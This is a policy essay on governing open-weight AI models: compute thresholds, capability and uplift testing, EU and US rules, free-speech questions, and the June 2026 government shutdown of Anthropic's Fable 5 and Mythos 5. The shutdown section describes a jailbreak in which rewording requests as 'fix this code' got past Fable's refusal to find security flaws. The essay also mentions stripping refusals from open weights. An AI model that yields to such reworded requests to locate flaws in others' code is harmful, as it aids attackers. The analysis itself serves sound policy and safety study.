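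Washington's other policies make a safety agreement with Beijing harder to negotiate. Washington would be asking Beijing to restrain the same companies that the US is cutting off from chips and threatening with sanctions. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that the agreement was another way to hold China back, and they might ask for chips in return. Amodei, who wants both global testing and stricter chip controls, would have to hope that Beijing values protection from biological weapons enough to agree without getting chips.

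## Whether thresholds and pre-release tests select the right models

Any national or international control that acts before release needs a way to identify dangerous models. Lawmakers have mostly used two kinds of threshold. A compute threshold covers every model trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. A capability threshold covers every model that reaches a set level on tests of dangerous skills. Both can miss dangerous models or cover harmless ones.

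### Counting operations

The usual estimate of the operations needed to train a language model is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. Each weight takes part in about two operations when the model reads a token, and in about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it.

The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the January 2025 export rule and California's 2025 law SB 53 used 10²⁶. The table applies the formula to figures that three developers published.

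| Open-weight model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 with comparatively little extra training, and R1 was far better than Llama 3.1 at mathematics. The European threshold therefore covered Llama 3.1 but not R1, the stronger model.

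Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, so it would pass the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations after training on about 16 trillion tokens, roughly what Moonshot used for K2. It would pass the American threshold of 10²⁶ after about 160 trillion. K3 is therefore probably above the European threshold and may well be below the American one. The same applies to K3.1 Pro if it is built the same way, and that model matched Mythos 5 in a simulated network attack. These estimates leave out later training by trial and error, which can add a good deal of computation.

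A compute threshold also misses abilities that don't come from a long training run, such as those gained through distillation or a better harness. Small models trained on DNA and protein sequences can also matter for biological weapons, so Biden's order gave them a separate threshold of 10²³ operations.

Regulators use compute anyway because it is practical. A developer knows the approximate figure before training starts, and officials can compare it with the chips and electricity the developer paid for. Officials don't have to agree on what counts as dangerous, and a developer can't lower the figure by choosing easy tests.

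### How a compute threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time until it needs a tenth as much is

*t* = ln 10 / ln *r*

If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take 10²⁵ about 2.1 years later. The threefold rate is close to a 2024 estimate from Epoch AI that the compute needed halved about every eight months. The estimate's range was 5 to 14 months, so a tenfold fall would take 1.4 to 3.9 years. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

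| Yearly fall in compute needed | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years |
| 4-fold | 1.7 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year |

Biden's order set its threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in October 2023 would take about 3 × 10²⁴ by December 2026. If it falls fourfold each year, the same capability would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴, which is less than Moonshot used for K2. These estimates describe general performance, and the compute needed for skill at hacking or biology may fall at a different rate. The 13-fold yearly fall in running costs does not apply to training.

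A regulator could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the regulator would have to cut the threshold tenfold about every two years to keep covering equally dangerous models, and each cut would bring in more universities and small companies whose models are harmless. If the threshold stays fixed, more developers exceed it as budgets grow, while models with the capabilities that worried lawmakers in 2023 take less compute to train and fall further below it.

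The number is therefore best used to decide which models have to be tested. It is too weak a measure of what a model can do to decide which weights a developer may publish.

### What a capability test measures

To test safely whether a model helps people make a pandemic virus, evaluators divide the work into steps, choose the steps at which most people fail, and write harmless tasks that need similar skills. For example, a model that finds the error in an ordinary laboratory protocol might also help a novice whose attempt to grow a virus keeps failing. But the harmless task may be easier than the real one, or attackers may usually fail for a reason the task doesn't test, such as being unable to buy the materials.

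Zhang describes three main methods. Automated assessments put set questions or tasks to the model and score the results, which makes them cheap to repeat. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. Uplift trials compare people who use the model with people who do not:

*uplift* = *P*(success with the model) − *P*(success without it)

An uplift trial comes closest to measuring how much a model helps someone cause harm, but it is slow and usually small. If 4 of 20 novices succeed with the model and 2 of 20 succeed with only the internet, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −12 to +32 points, so the trial could not distinguish a useless model from a very dangerous one.

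Even larger tests give better evidence of danger than of safety. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic acknowledged that even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately well-funded state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

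Pre-release tests can miss a dangerous ability partly because testers make fewer attempts than an attacker can. If a model completes a certain attack in 1% of attempts, testers who try 50 times have a 61% chance of seeing no success. Someone with the weights who tries 500 times has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. A host might notice 500 attempts from one account and close the account, but no host monitors attempts on a private machine.

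### Testing the model an attacker would build

Testers have to remove an open-weight model's refusals before they judge it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss and Thinking Machines did with Inkling. They also have to decide how much effort to put into altering it, because a weekend of fine-tuning on a rented chip and a year of work by a state laboratory can produce very different models from the same weights.

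Zhang found that evaluators often don't state what kind of attacker they assume. He proposes that they describe the attacker before the test by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, equipment, money and time. He compares this to medical trials, in which researchers write down their analysis plan before they see any data. A developer that chose its attacker after seeing the results could pick one too weak to cause alarm.

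If a test specifies the attacker, passing it means only that the model is safe against that kind of attacker. A model that is safe against a lone novice with $500 might be unsafe against ten biologists with a laboratory. Regulators would still have to decide which attackers a publicly released model must withstand, a question Zhang leaves for later work.

Better tools and prompts can also bring out skills after release, as further training can. A new harness might let an old model check its own work or keep track of a long attack. Testers can allow for this with a safety margin. If *s* is the altered model's score, *g* is the gain expected from later improvements and *L* is the dangerous level, the developer publishes only if

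*s* + *g* < *L*

Suppose the dangerous level is 60 and the altered model scores 48. The developer allows 5 points for later gains and publishes the model, since 53 is still below 60. If a harness released the following year adds 15 points, the public has a model that scores 63. A developer that had hosted the model instead of publishing it could test it again and restrict access.

Nobody knows *g* in advance, and a cautious allowance for it would hold back many models that never become dangerous. Tse and colleagues accept holding back some of these models when they set a lower danger level for open models than for hosted ones. They give no general figure for the margin and report that thresholds specific to open-weight models did not yet exist.

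Compute and capability thresholds can be used together, but the combination has its own errors. In a hypothetical year, developers release 200 open-weight models, four of them dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of the harmless ones. A compute threshold covers 30 models, including three of the four dangerous ones.

| | Test every model | Test only models above the compute threshold |
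|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 200 | 30 |
| Harmless models blocked | about 10 | 1 or 2 |
| Dangerous models missed, on average | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The compute threshold saves most of the work and spares most of the harmless models. It also triples the number of dangerous models that get through, mainly because one of the four was too small to be tested. A regulator could reduce that number by also testing smaller models that do unusually well on public benchmarks.

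### European law

The EU's AI Act is the main law in force that applies a threshold to open-weight models. It presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "systemic risk". The European Commission can also place smaller models in this category on other grounds, such as their abilities or number of users, and a developer can try to persuade it that a model above the threshold doesn't pose systemic risk.

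The Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless the model has systemic risk. In that case, the developer must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents, just as the developer of a closed model must. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

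Some open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The Commission's guidelines exclude models whose licences require certain commercial users to get separate permission. Moonshot's licence for K3 has such a term, so K3 probably wouldn't qualify.

The Act requires no official approval before release. If a model turns out to be dangerous, the Commission can fine its developer or order the model withdrawn or recalled, but a recall would not reach copies people have already downloaded. People who alter the model afterwards mostly don't take on the developer's duties, because the guidelines generally treat someone as the developer of an altered model only if the alteration took more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that.

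### American rules up to December 2026

The United States has moved from monitoring open weights towards testing frontier models, but the testing excludes open weights. In 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advised the government to monitor the risks of open weights but not restrict them yet. It found too little evidence to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. The NTIA wanted officials to collect evidence, compare it with agreed warning signs and act if the risk grew. Zhang notes that governments still have no clear procedure for moving from monitoring to restriction.

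The January 2025 export rule would have set a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations for closed weights. It exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one. The second exemption reflected the rainwater objection, since controlling a closed model would achieve little if a more powerful open one was available. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access*, the law firm Gibson Dunn expected enough of the rule to survive the change of administration for companies to start preparing. But the Trump administration withdrew it that May and promised a replacement whose form was still undecided, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. The export rule that took effect in November 2026 concerns access to chips and sets no threshold for publishing weights.

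President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), uses a capability threshold. It lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of hacking skill. The 30-day screening is voluntary, and the order does not authorise any compulsory licence for publishing or distributing a model.

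Keeping the test secret stops developers from training their models to pass it, but also stops outsiders from checking whether it measures the right skills. The test is also narrow, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens could fall below the threshold.

The order does not mention open weights. The unpublished framework that the White House showed to companies on 4 August excluded open-weight models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it defined a covered model as a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without defining either term. An industry source later told Axios that the definition amounted to "you know what I mean".

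The exclusion is odd because every model is closed until its developer publishes the weights. The framework makes coverage depend on a company's plans, and exempts the kind of release that nobody can reverse. A company might avoid a review by announcing that it will publish the weights. In the administration's defense, a voluntary American review was never likely to attract the Chinese laboratories that lead in open weights. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Axios that officials seemed to fear domination by a few closed companies more than competition from Chinese models.

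The exclusion may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies at the same August meeting that they were considering adding open models. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found that the framework was still unpublished and its coverage still unclear.

Congress began to consider stronger rules at the end of 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to run tests and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. None had become law by early December, and any bill that does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. A White House task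 force also gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

| Measure | Threshold | Treatment of open weights | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Full duties if the model has systemic risk | In force |
| January 2025 export rule | 10²⁶ operations | Exempt once published | Withdrawn |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Same disclosure duties as closed models | In force |
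| 2026 federal review | Classified hacking test | Apparently excluded | Voluntary |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models | Approval before release | Proposed |

### Whether weights are speech

An American licensing rule for open weights would probably face a free-speech lawsuit under the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are rules that block publication rather than punish it afterwards. No American court has yet decided whether weights are speech, so lawyers look to the encryption cases of the 1990s.

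Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him publish the program or a paper describing it without a licence. He sued, and according to an essay in Lawfare, a district court held that both the paper and the source code, the human-readable form of a program, were speech. In 1999 two of three appeal judges agreed that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The full appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, the government relaxed its rules, and the case ended without a binding decision.

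Other courts gave more limited protection:

| Case | Was code speech? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Karn* (1996) | The court assumed so | It upheld export controls on a disk of encryption code |
| *Bernstein* (1999) | Yes, for source code | Licensing rules unlawful, but the opinion was withdrawn |
| *Junger* (2000) | Yes, for source code | The appeals court sent the case back for another hearing |
| *Corley* (2001) | Yes, but code also does things | The court upheld a ban on posting DeCSS |

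The Corley case concerned a program that unlocked DVDs. The judges accepted that programmers communicate through code, but they let the government regulate what the code did when run. The encryption cases therefore do not establish a general right to publish software, though activists often cite them as if they did.

Weights are harder to call speech than source code is. Programmers write source code partly for other programmers to read, whereas training software produces weights, which are mainly used to run a model and which nobody can read as an explanation of anything. The Lawfare essay on Bernstein cites such differences in arguing that there is no general right to distribute weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, written during a dispute over a California bill, also found the free-speech objection weak, though its authors disagreed about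 whether the bill was good policy.

On the opposing side, Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, argues that the First Amendment protects AI outputs because Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and because companies make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's limits. Another essay in Lawfare argues that rules on language models should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling need and use the least restrictive means.

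The right to receive information could matter most in a dispute over Chinese models. A foreign company operating abroad has no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want its weights do. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. That decision may not extend to model weights, which are not much like pamphlets.

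Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to make a model but not its weights. If they are right, the government could stop a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights but not the method used to make it. Other developers could then use that method to train their own models, as Moonshot did with DeepSeek's design. Much independent development would therefore remain beyond the government's control, even if it could restrict copying.

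They regard an order classifying AI research as a classic prior restraint. The government tried something close to that in 1979, when it got a court order to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information.

### What a lawful licensing scheme would need

Mark and Scher think that courts would probably let the government require approval before an open release, but that Congress would have to pass a new law for it. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme either way. That would be sensible, since a single loss in court could end a scheme without them.

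The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in 1965, in a case about film censorship, and other cases added to them. A cautious law on weights would include:

- published criteria that are specific enough to keep officials from refusing a licence because they dislike the developer or its views
- a short, fixed deadline for the decision
- a quick hearing before a judge if officials refuse
- a duty on the government to go to court and justify the refusal

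Courts have relaxed some of these requirements for licences that don't depend on the content of speech, such as permits for gatherings in parks. Lawyers could argue either way about whether a test of hacking skill concerns content, because the test examines what a model can write. A rule aimed at a model's political opinions would be much harder to defend in court.

The 2026 review has a time limit but no public criteria. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the test, but none to hide how the programme works. For now the government can answer that participation is voluntary. MacCarthy doubts that, because companies that refuse may face export controls. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also calls the scheme voluntary in name only. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that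 officials may not use threats to make private companies suppress speech on their behalf, so even an informal system could be challenged in court.

Export law is another option, but it has limits too. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) concludes that courts usually defer to export agencies and that the existing controls on AI software cover only a few kinds of closed-weight AI. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models.

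The rainwater objection could matter legally on either route. Before the Commerce Department controls an emerging technology under the 2018 export law, it has to consider whether other countries are developing it, how a control would affect American developers, and how well the control would limit the technology's spread abroad. In a free-speech case, even under the more lenient standard that courts applied to DeCSS, the government would need to show that its rule would materially reduce a real harm. It would struggle to show this if an equally capable model were already on Hugging Face. It would have a much better case for restricting a model several months ahead of every published rival, provided its tests could show the difference.

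## Who is burdened and who is protected by a restriction

A restriction can prevent some harm and still cost more than it saves, because it also affects people who use the model honestly. Suppose each of *U* honest users loses a benefit *c*, and each of *A* attackers would have done extra damage *h* with the model. If a share *s* of the attackers switch to another model that is just as good, the restriction is worth having when

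(1 − *s*)*Ah* > *Uc*

In a hypothetical case, a restriction costs a million honest users $100 each, or $100 million in total. Without it, 100 attackers would each do $2 million more damage. The restriction prevents $200 million of damage if no attacker finds a substitute and none if they all do, so it breaks even when half of them switch. Honest users can switch too, which lowers *c*, so good alternatives reduce both the damage a restriction prevents and its cost.

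### What open weights give honest users

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the joint industry letter of 24 July 2026, argued that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced models without training one or paying frontier prices for every task. At the prices in the British hacking tests, a firm that spent $125,000 a month on Claude Opus 4.5 for tasks DeepSeek V4-Pro does equally well could pay $2,800 instead. Customers of closed models probably benefit too, because sellers have to charge less when buyers can switch.

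Customers who run a model themselves can also keep their data in-house, adapt the model to their work and go on using it if the developer raises its prices or closes. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) counted more than 160,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 140,000 from Meta's Llama. Brooks, who used to lead public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image models, points out that a company using a hosted model has only the host's promise that its data will stay private.

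Independent researchers gain the most from having the weights. Hossain's team could attack the safeguards of 21 models because it could download the models, and much of what the public knows about how safeguards fail comes from work like this. A closed developer can let outsiders test its models, but it decides who may test them and what they may try.

The signatories compared this scrutiny to the way many programmers find and repair faults in open-source software. The comparison fits finding faults better than repairing them. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and send in a correction, but nobody can read weights that way. A corrected model also does not replace the copies people already have. In the July statement for Anthropic, Amodei disputed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

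He also disputed the signatories' claim that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Hugging Face's reliance on GLM-5.2 after the July attack supports that claim. Several large security companies signed the letter, including CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. So did many companies that profit from open models, such as Nvidia, which sells the chips, and Fireworks AI and Together AI, which sell access. Their financial interest biases them about the danger of open models, but they are well informed about the burden a restriction would impose.

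The letter is weakest on timing. It called for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which is sensible for fraud because a government can watch losses grow and respond. But if a model could help someone start a pandemic, the harm might not be demonstrated until a pandemic had begun.

### The June 2026 shutdown

The best-documented restriction so far applied to two closed models. It is good evidence of the burdens a restriction can impose, but it shows little about whether a government can control open weights.

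On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations that wanted to find flaws in their own software. Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told the administration that it had got past Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also called officials.

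Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model does what its safeguards should prevent. Fable refused when they asked it to review code with known flaws for security problems. When they asked it to "fix this code", it wrote repairs, and the researchers turned these into scripts for testing them. An attacker could use the same request to locate flaws in someone else's code. This account comes from Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). She argued that Anthropic could not block the technique without making Fable worse for defenders, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it.

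Accounts of the next day conflict. According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks said that the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source at Anthropic told Axios that officials called at 1 pm on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that a source close to the company denied it had ever refused to fix anything. Officials may have had a second motive. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that they suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak.

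The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. It barred every foreign national from both models, including people in the United States and some of the company's own staff. American export law treats sharing a controlled technology with a foreigner as an export, even if both people are in the same office. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 pm.

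On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable became available again the next day.

No public evidence shows that the shutdown improved security. In one case, Amazon's researchers got Fable to write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic gave the same problem to eight other models, and all eight could do it, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also thought that Amazon's findings were not unique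 to Anthropic's models. If Anthropic and Stamos were right, almost every attacker who wanted this particular ability could have found it elsewhere, and *s* was close to 1.

In the government's defence, a narrow jailbreak might have led someone to a wider one that exposed everything Mythos could do, though by the end of June Anthropic knew of nobody who had found one. An official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar Mythos set. Stopping a hosted model while experts investigate is also a fairly safe mistake, because the company can switch it back on.

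The dispute led to some changes. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks dangerous ones, which stopped Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards. These changes are benefits of the shutdown only if Anthropic would not have agreed to them otherwise, which the two sides dispute.

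### What defenders lost and what rivals released

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported that more than 40 people had signed by the evening of 14 June, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that nearly 150 security leaders had signed two days later. The signatories feared that AI companies, to avoid the same treatment, would remove abilities defenders rely on.

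Defenders had benefited a lot from these models. Ten days before the order, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the first 50 or so partners had used the earlier Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. The Firefox team fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found in a single release, according to *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* by Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, which makes Firefox.

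Some partners kept the older model, Mythos Preview, throughout. Outlook Business reported that Cisco and Dragos, which both work in network security, confirmed they still had it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost the invitation it had just received to join the programme. The order therefore hurt some American allies more than the large American companies that had joined early.

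A shortage of repairs also limited what 18 days of searching for flaws could have achieved. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects, which had patched 97 (6%). Krikorian used these figures to argue that maintainers desperately needed the models. But with about 1,500 reported flaws still unpatched, losing a tool for finding more may have done little immediate damage. In a May letter published by Rep. Latta's office (2026), members of Congress warned that existing processes could not handle so many AI-discovered flaws. A better argument for access is that a model can also write the repairs, as Amazon's researchers had Fable do.

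The security leaders' letter also claimed that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If so, neither attackers nor defenders lost much from the shutdown. Defenders may take longer to switch models, though, because a bank has to review a new supplier before sending it source code, while a criminal can change models in an afternoon. The head of the security firm Nozomi Networks told SC Media that policy binds defenders and not attackers. Nobody has published a count of how many flaws stayed open or how many attacks succeeded because of the shutdown.

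Rivals used the order to promote their own models. On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model. Z.ai advertised it as AI without borders that any business could run on its own hardware, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Qwen. Graylin and Rosenwasser call these announcements responses to American policy. But training a model takes longer than a few days, so the order could have influenced the timing and advertising but not the models themselves. GLM-5.2 was also not a substitute for Mythos, which did far better in the simulated network attack.

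The R Street Institute argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic on OpenRouter in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. That rise began long before the June shutdown, so most of it probably had other causes, especially price. Lost trust is harder to measure but may last longer. Foreign companies that build products on a hosted American model now know that they could lose access to it in an evening.

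If Beijing had ordered Z.ai to withdraw GLM-5.2 a week after its release, the company could not have switched off the copies people had already downloaded. Law-abiding businesses might have stopped using the model, but hackers on Russian-language forums would have kept their copies. According to R Street, these hackers were discussing how to strip the model's safeguards. The Anthropic order burdened users heavily, but it stopped everyone from using Fable. An order against published weights might burden honest users as much and stop far fewer attackers.

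### Attack and defence in different fields

Krikorian argued that openness has consistently favoured defenders, who are more numerous and better coordinated than attackers. In software, this depends on whether people repair the flaws that defenders find. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Defenders search first and find each one with probability *d*, and maintainers repair a share *f* of those. Attackers then find each flaw with probability *a*. If the searches are independent, the number of flaws attackers can use is

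*Na*(1 − *df*)

The table uses a program with 1,000 flaws. The last column applies the 6% repair rate from May.

| Attackers find | Defenders find | Usable flaws if maintainers repair everything reported | Usable flaws if they repair 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 90 | 99 |
| 50% | 50% | 250 | 485 |
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 851 |
| 10% | 90% | 10 | 95 |
| 90% | 10% | 810 | 895 |

If maintainers repair everything, better tools for both sides help attackers at first and defenders later, once few flaws are left to find. If maintainers repair only 6%, better tools mainly help attackers. Even giving defenders a strong model first would achieve little, because it would cut the number of flaws attackers can use only from 99 to 95. The 6% was an early count and maintainers will have repaired more since, but the example shows why funding repairs can matter as much as choosing who gets a model.

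A patch protects nobody until people install it. Browsers and phones update themselves, often within days, but hospital equipment and factory controllers may run old software for years. Microsoft issued a patch for one Windows flaw in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to disrupt about a third of England's NHS trusts, many of which had not installed the patch.

Biological defence is slower because somebody has to make and deliver a physical product. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain and the United States authorised their first vaccines that December. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. An AI model might shorten the design stage further, but trials, manufacturing and delivery took most of the time.

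Would-be attackers also face practical obstacles, including difficult laboratory work. If biology favours attackers despite these obstacles, as Amodei fears, releasing a dangerous model's weights would help attackers within months but defenders only after years.

Restrictions also burden honest users less in biology than in software security. Blocking help with finding and fixing software flaws burdens millions of programmers. Few people have a legitimate reason to ask how to make a virus more dangerous, and those who do mostly work in laboratories that a host could vet. The case for restricting a biological capability is therefore stronger on both sides of the inequality, because *h* is larger and *Uc* is smaller.

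### The attacks of autumn 2026

In late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other technology and financial companies called for urgent work on cyber defence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI, Anthropic, others urge cyber defense action as AI models improve* (2026). Their letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicted that AI-enabled attacks would become far more common within months and called the time remaining a "defenders' window".

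Attacks increased almost at once. On 24 November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software that was built for organisations to test their own defences and that lets AI agents carry out many steps of an attack. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as saying that they combined this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The most prominent of these programs, Artex, was reportedly involved in an attack on the European Commission. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI.

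Open models are therefore helping criminals, and the harm to their victims is a downside of publishing weights. It is unclear how much of this harm involves open models, because the NCSC did not say how many attackers used them and how many bought stolen or resold access to closed models. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 on 28 August, just before the rise began, but the NCSC did not link the two.

The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and had no tools that a typical attacker didn't already have. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. According to CyberScoop's account of the same NCSC post (November 2026), good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks the agency had seen. Older open models are probably good enough for these attacks, and nobody can recall them. Withholding the next model would therefore do much less to prevent such attacks than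 installing patches and protecting accounts.

But many organisations have neglected such precautions for years. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. The agency's advice may also become outdated quickly, because good practice stops attacks on known weaknesses and the best models can find new ones. In December the agency warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress at the frontier had changed the risk for every organisation.

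### Whether restriction entrenches a few firms

Brooks warned that keeping open models behind the frontier would create "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies have to rent essential tools from a handful of companies. He argued that even neutral rules favour closed developers. A company that hosts a model can meet a legal duty to monitor customers or cut off a dangerous one, but a publisher of weights cannot. A law that makes developers liable for what strangers do with altered models exposes a publisher to a risk it cannot measure or limit.

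The evidence that restrictions entrench established AI companies is strongest for a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Chinese companies published all the leading open models in the 2026 hacking comparisons, so a ban would remove the closest competitors to American hosted models. Amodei acknowledged in July that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal.

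Compulsory testing need not have this effect. Suppose a full set of tests costs $2 million. That adds 0.4% to the cost of a model that took $500 million to train, but 40% to the cost of one that took $5 million. An exemption for weaker models, which Amodei supports, would spare most small developers. As training gets cheaper, more of them will build models capable enough to require testing, and a government could then pay for the tests. Brooks accepts that governments could require independent evaluations of frontier models before release, so he objects more to licensing and open-ended liability than to testing.

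The restrictions of mid-2026 did not favour the companies that critics accused of wanting them. Anthropic lost its best product for 18 days. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, reportedly at the government's request (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). OpenAI and Google also signed the letter in favour of open weights, although both sell closed models. These facts are hard to reconcile with a simple plan to regulate competitors away, though they don't reveal what any company privately hopes for.

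The high cost of training also concentrates the market, even without regulation. Brooks acknowledges that only a few rich firms may be able to build frontier open models, and that they may publish them only for a time. Alibaba already does not release the weights of some of its best models. Leaving open weights unrestricted would preserve competition only as long as some wealthy company kept releasing its models.

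Entrenchment was more visible among the users of restricted models than among their developers. Chatham House observed that when Mythos 5 came back on 26 June, the government reserved it for large American companies and agencies. They could repair their systems while smaller firms and foreign agencies waited for access. A government that uses staged access to help defenders could reserve places for the volunteers who maintain open-source software, since large companies also run the volunteers' code.
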